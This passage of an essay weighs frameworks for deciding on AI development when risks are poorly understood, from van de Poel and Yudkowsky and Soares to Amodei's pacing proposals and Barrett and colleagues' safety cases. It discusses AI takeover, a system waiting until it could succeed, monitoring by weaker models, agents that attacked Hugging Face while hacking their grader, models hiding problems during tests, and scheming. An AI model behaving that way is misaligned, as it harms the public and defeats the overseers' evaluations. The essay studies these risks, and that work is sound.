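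Gardiner's limited version of the rule would have failed to stop Midgley from going ahead with CFCs in 1930, because nobody then could have described how they destroy ozone. The unlimited version would have stopped him, but it would also have blocked nearly every other new technology.

AI also fits badly with the condition that people care little about the gains. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Jonas could correctly answer that humanity survives many such deaths, but patients have a strong reason to want a rule that also gives weight to their survival.

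### Van de Poel: treat the technology as an experiment

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in "An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology" (2016) that people cannot reliably assess a technology's risks and benefits until they have some experience of using it. He concludes that introducing the technology is an experiment on society, and that the people who run the experiment should follow rules like those for medical research on human subjects.

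Van de Poel lists 16 conditions for an experiment. For instance, the organisers should first learn what they can by other means, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. The table applies six of the other conditions to the flattering ChatGPT update and to a harm that nobody can undo.

| Condition | The ChatGPT update of April 2025 | A harm that nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor what happens | OpenAI saw the problem within about two days | Fails if the damage comes before any sign of it |
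| Be able and willing to stop | OpenAI restored the old version | Stopping prevents more harm but repairs nothing |
| Contain the risk | OpenAI could withdraw the model, but not advice that users had already followed | Still works if the barriers hold |
| Increase the scale gradually | A small trial, then general release | Works only if the danger appears at a small scale |
| Let people withdraw | Users could leave, though nobody had asked them to take part | Fails if the harm reaches people who never used the technology |
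| Make any harm reversible, or compensate for it | Possible for most users | Fails if nobody survives to receive compensation |

How well gradual release works depends on how quickly harm appears. Suppose a company gives a sedative to 100 women in early pregnancy in the first month, and doubles the number every month. If injuries become visible only at birth, eight months later, the company will be treating 25,600 women a month by the time it sees the first injury. To learn from each step before taking the next, it would have to wait at least as long as the harm takes to appear. With CFCs, that would have meant waiting decades.

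Van de Poel could reply that his framework already forbids the worst experiments, since one that might kill everyone cannot meet his conditions on containment and reversibility. But the organisers can apply those conditions only if they know beforehand that the harm might be irreversible. Refrigerator makers in 1930 could have met every condition they knew how to check and still added chlorine to the stratosphere. His approach, like Collingridge's, works best where the early steps are harmless in themselves. The physicists at Oak Ridge took such a step when they fused nitrogen a few nuclei at a time.

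### Yudkowsky and Soares: no second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that smarter-than-human AI could do harm that nobody would survive to correct. Their argument, much of it as Kraus summarises it, has five steps:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humanity as a whole, and no law of physics stands in their way.
2. With present training methods, the companies cannot choose the goals of such a system, and it will probably end up with strange ones.
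3. A system with such goals and enough ability would defeat humanity.
4. Tests on weaker systems cannot show that the methods will work on this one, because an AI that people can test safely is "operating under a different regime".
5. If the methods fail, nobody will be left to try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that humanity "only gets one shot" at superintelligence, whereas people can learn from an exploded nuclear power plant and do better next time. Doctors, for example, learned about the dangers of chloroform from patients who died under it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people must understand how to control superintelligence before anyone builds it. In the meantime, they want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. If they are right, superintelligence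 would be close to Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability, except that people have already identified the danger.

Kraus accepts that they may be right but thinks they have not proved several of these steps. An AI could be very intelligent and still lack power if, for example, biological laboratories tightened their security and cheap language models monitored more capable ones for signs of malice. Kraus also asks why there should be a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to end everything. If ability rises gradually, each generation will resemble the last, and people can use each one to help make the next safer.

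Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that some system will be the first that can take over, however smoothly ability rises. A takeover would need many steps to go right, so the chance of success could rise steeply, as it does on the ten-step tasks that earn credit only for a perfect answer. If a system's chance of getting each of ten independent steps right rose from 63 to 93 per cent, its chance of getting all ten right would rise from about 1 per cent to about 48 per cent.

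The same numbers also support Kraus's view, because a system with a 1 per cent chance would fail 99 times in 100, and its failures would alarm everyone. But a system that could tell its chances were poor, and waited, would give no such warning. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents did not wait, which is some evidence that early warnings will come. But it is weak evidence about a takeover, because according to Amodei the agents were trying to hack the "grader" that scored them.

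If tests on weaker systems cannot show that a method will work, anyone who requires understanding first would have to show it from theory. That would take something like the bounding argument of 1946, and nobody knows how to make one for superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a reason to stop developing it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: build resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change society gradually rather than at a single decisive moment, leaving society time to notice harms and respond. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that better AI methods change society only after companies have turned them into products, people have learned to use the products, and organisations have rearranged their work. Each stage takes time, and caution and regulation slow it further where mistakes are dangerous. Factories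 took about forty years to gain much from electric power because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

They also think that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments should choose policies that would help in many possible futures. They call this approach resilience, and it includes reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and better defending computer systems against any attacker. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a single failure could then do more damage.

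On this view, controlling an AI system does not require understanding its weights. A company can give an AI agent only the permissions it needs, keep a record of what it does and install a switch that cuts it off, like the futures exchange's automatic pause. In a guide to their essay that September, Narayanan and Kapoor added that "normal" does not mean predictable. They expect AI to affect society in ways nobody foresees.

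The main difficulty is that AI can do harm before anyone adopts it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks did nothing to prevent the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a security failure with familiar remedies. Amodei himself says the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, though he expects far worse from more capable agents.

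Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded part of the point. In November 2025 they wrote an essay with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that if companies soon built and deployed much stronger AI, it would not be a normal technology. They still disagree about how likely that is.

A slow spread helps only if people use the time it gives them. The makers of leaded petrol kept selling it for decades despite early warnings. Governments acted much faster on CFCs, but they had time to do so because the harm built up gradually.

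### Amodei: slow down, but do not stop

In April 2025 Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, called the progress of AI "inexorable" and wrote that people could steer it but not stop it. By September 2026 he wanted to slow it down. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face attack also worried him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

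Amodei proposed three steps to take while training continues. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

He wrote that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but he did not promise that a delay would bring a full understanding of the models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists four things he expects companies to improve in that time: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation.

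Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, explains Amodei's proposals more fully. Operational excellence includes monitoring models and isolating them properly during tests. Interpretability would work almost like a brain scan. Amodei also wants a wider range of tests, because more capable models get better at seeming well behaved while hiding real problems. Ball's title overstates the role of understanding, which is only part of what Amodei wants the time for.

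Interpretability researchers disagree about how much they could learn in a year or two. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team said it had turned from the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering models to solving particular safety problems. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, was more hopeful. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023. Using newer AI tools, he now estimated that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

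This is a large improvement, but GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and has 307,200 neurons, while the leading models have millions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that seems harmless might do something different in combination with others.

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares AI with steam engines, which were in practical use for more than a century before scientists developed thermodynamics to explain them. Nobody knows whether AI will take as long to explain, but the comparison gives no reason to expect that two years will be enough.

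Amodei says it would have made little sense for companies to slow down in 2023, because studying the alignment risks of the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can now learn a great deal from today's models. This is plausible, but Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that if the models of 2023 were too different from today's to be worth studying, today's may also be too different from the ones he fears.

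In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

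Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This gap is serious because slowing down is sensible if careful work can make the risk very small, but otherwise only postpones the disaster. Amodei replies in effect that the risk depends on what people choose to do. That is surely true, but it does not show that any available choice would make the risk small enough. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Indian Express notes, so Amodei, its chief executive, had a financial interest in the conclusion that companies can build AI safely.

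The plan also needs help from governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. By November, though, the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It had also made an agreement with AI companies that recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, but neither measure commits anyone to a slower pace.

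### Harm from technology that works as intended

Most of this debate concerns AI that does something its makers did not want. In "Thinking About Risks From AI" (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who then worked on AI policy at Oxford, argued that people who think only about accidents and misuse overlook a third danger, which they called structural risk. This is harm that comes from how a technology changes people's situation, or from the pressures under which they build and use it.

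Misuse and structural risk can exist even when a technology's makers fully understand it and can predict its behaviour. Police may misuse a face-recognition system to identify protesters, even though it works exactly as intended. A system that tracks submarines perfectly could make nuclear war more likely. Countries with nuclear weapons keep some of them on submarines so that no surprise attack can destroy them all. A government that feared losing its submarines might be tempted to fire first in a crisis, even though nobody had misused the tracking system and it had worked as designed.

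Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this with an avalanche. A skier may set it off, but it is often more useful to ask how the slope became so steep.

Competition can also prevent companies from meeting either test. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to study a model for another year before releasing it. The table gives invented values for what one company gains, and the other company faces the same choice.

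| | The other company waits | The other company hurries |
|---|---|---|
| This company waits | 3 | 0 |
| This company hurries | 4 | 1 |

Each of the two companies gains more by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both therefore hurry and get a payoff of 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by waiting. Better prediction would not help them, because both can already foresee this outcome. They need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep, which is why Amodei wants outside evaluators to check what companies do.

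Kroll and colleagues write that commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities when it added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

A defender of the two criteria could reply that Boeing failed a test of understanding, since it relied on a record from outside the tested range. They could also say that Zwetsloot and Dafoe's objection applies only to people who ask about the device alone. Anyone who asks whether the wider consequences are predictable has to consider who would misuse the technology and how rivals would respond.

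This is a fair reply, but it makes the criteria much harder to meet, because it requires forecasts of what governments and competitors will do. A correct forecast also does not prevent harm on its own. The critics of leaded petrol in 1925 predicted an important part of the damage but had no power to stop the sales. A better understanding of the aircraft would not have been enough at Boeing either, because someone would also have had to give the engineers time to use it.

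### Making decision-makers show what they understand

The August 2026 proposal by Barrett and colleagues aims more narrowly to stop people from approving an AI system they do not understand. It builds on the safety case. In the kind it uses, the case's writers break a main claim, such as "this system is safe enough to use in our factory", into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. They then look for "defeaters", which are reasons that would undermine the case if true.

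Barrett and colleagues want two additions. One is a written justification that the available understanding is good enough for the decision. Its authors must show, for instance, that any simplifications are "true enough", an idea that comes from Elgin, and must explain where they disagree with other experts. The other is a personal statement by whoever makes the decision, covering four things:

| What the person must understand | What it includes | A question it might raise |
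|---|---|---|
| The safety justification | The claims, argument and evidence | Which piece of evidence matters most? |
| The system in its context | The AI and its surroundings | Who checks its work? |
| The decision | Its purpose, and the results of getting it wrong | Who could get hurt? |
| The choice of decision | Why people are deciding this and not something else | Should we be deciding about release yet? |

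For each of these, the person must show five abilities:

- Reason: trace how the main claims follow from the evidence.
- Explain: put the case into their own words for someone who doubts it.
- Predict: say what would happen to the case if the evidence were weaker or the use changed.
- Challenge: think of plausible objections, and notice when a case looks neat only because its authors have left out awkward facts.
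- Revise: say how the case would have to change to support the decision.

One suggested exercise is to defend the case without help from AI. In another, the decision-maker has to deal with a plausible but flawed argument that an AI wrote.

Nobody can understand everything, so a decision-maker may rely on experts but must say where and why. They also list what they do not understand and ask whether the decision depends on it. An anaesthetist can list how the gas works as something she does not understand and still go ahead, because her decisions depend on the dose and on watching the patient. A manager at Grünenthal who listed thalidomide's effects on embryos would have had to admit that the decision depended on them. But he would have needed to think of embryos first, and the method makes that more likely without guaranteeing it.

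The proposal also covers vague unease, such as that of the expert testers who thought the flattering version of ChatGPT felt slightly off. The decision-maker writes the unease down and investigates it. If the unease remains, it becomes a formal objection to the case.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two examples. The first was RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wants an AI agent to write their software. Four team members played experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks. They began with a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims.

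The team could not simply reuse this case because Google DeepMind had written it for use inside Google, with Google's own oversight. Barrett and colleagues also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted losses below $10 million. The team changed the imaginary company's decision from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. When the team compared its case with official British advice on disloyal employees, it also noticed that it had not considered whether an AI might manipulate the staff.

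The second example was the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, for which the team only sketched how the method would apply. There was no particular system to examine, so a justification would have to rely more on theory and indirect evidence. The team could still point out which parts of the argument had less support.

Barrett and colleagues report that the method improved the decision, the design and the safety case in a trial with an imaginary company, RobotCorp. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the method's developers ran the trial themselves, they had no comparison group, and an imaginary company loses nothing by postponing a release.

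They themselves admit a larger gap. Nobody has yet taken their tests of understanding, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish a chief executive who understands a system from one who has rehearsed the answers. They suspect that the ability to make predictions will be particularly important. If so, it should be possible to check the tests by finding out whether people who pass them later predict a system's behaviour better than those who fail.

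Reliance on experts is another open question. A chief executive may trust a technical director, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. If each of the first three has a 90 per cent chance of judging correctly whether the next understands, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 73 per cent.
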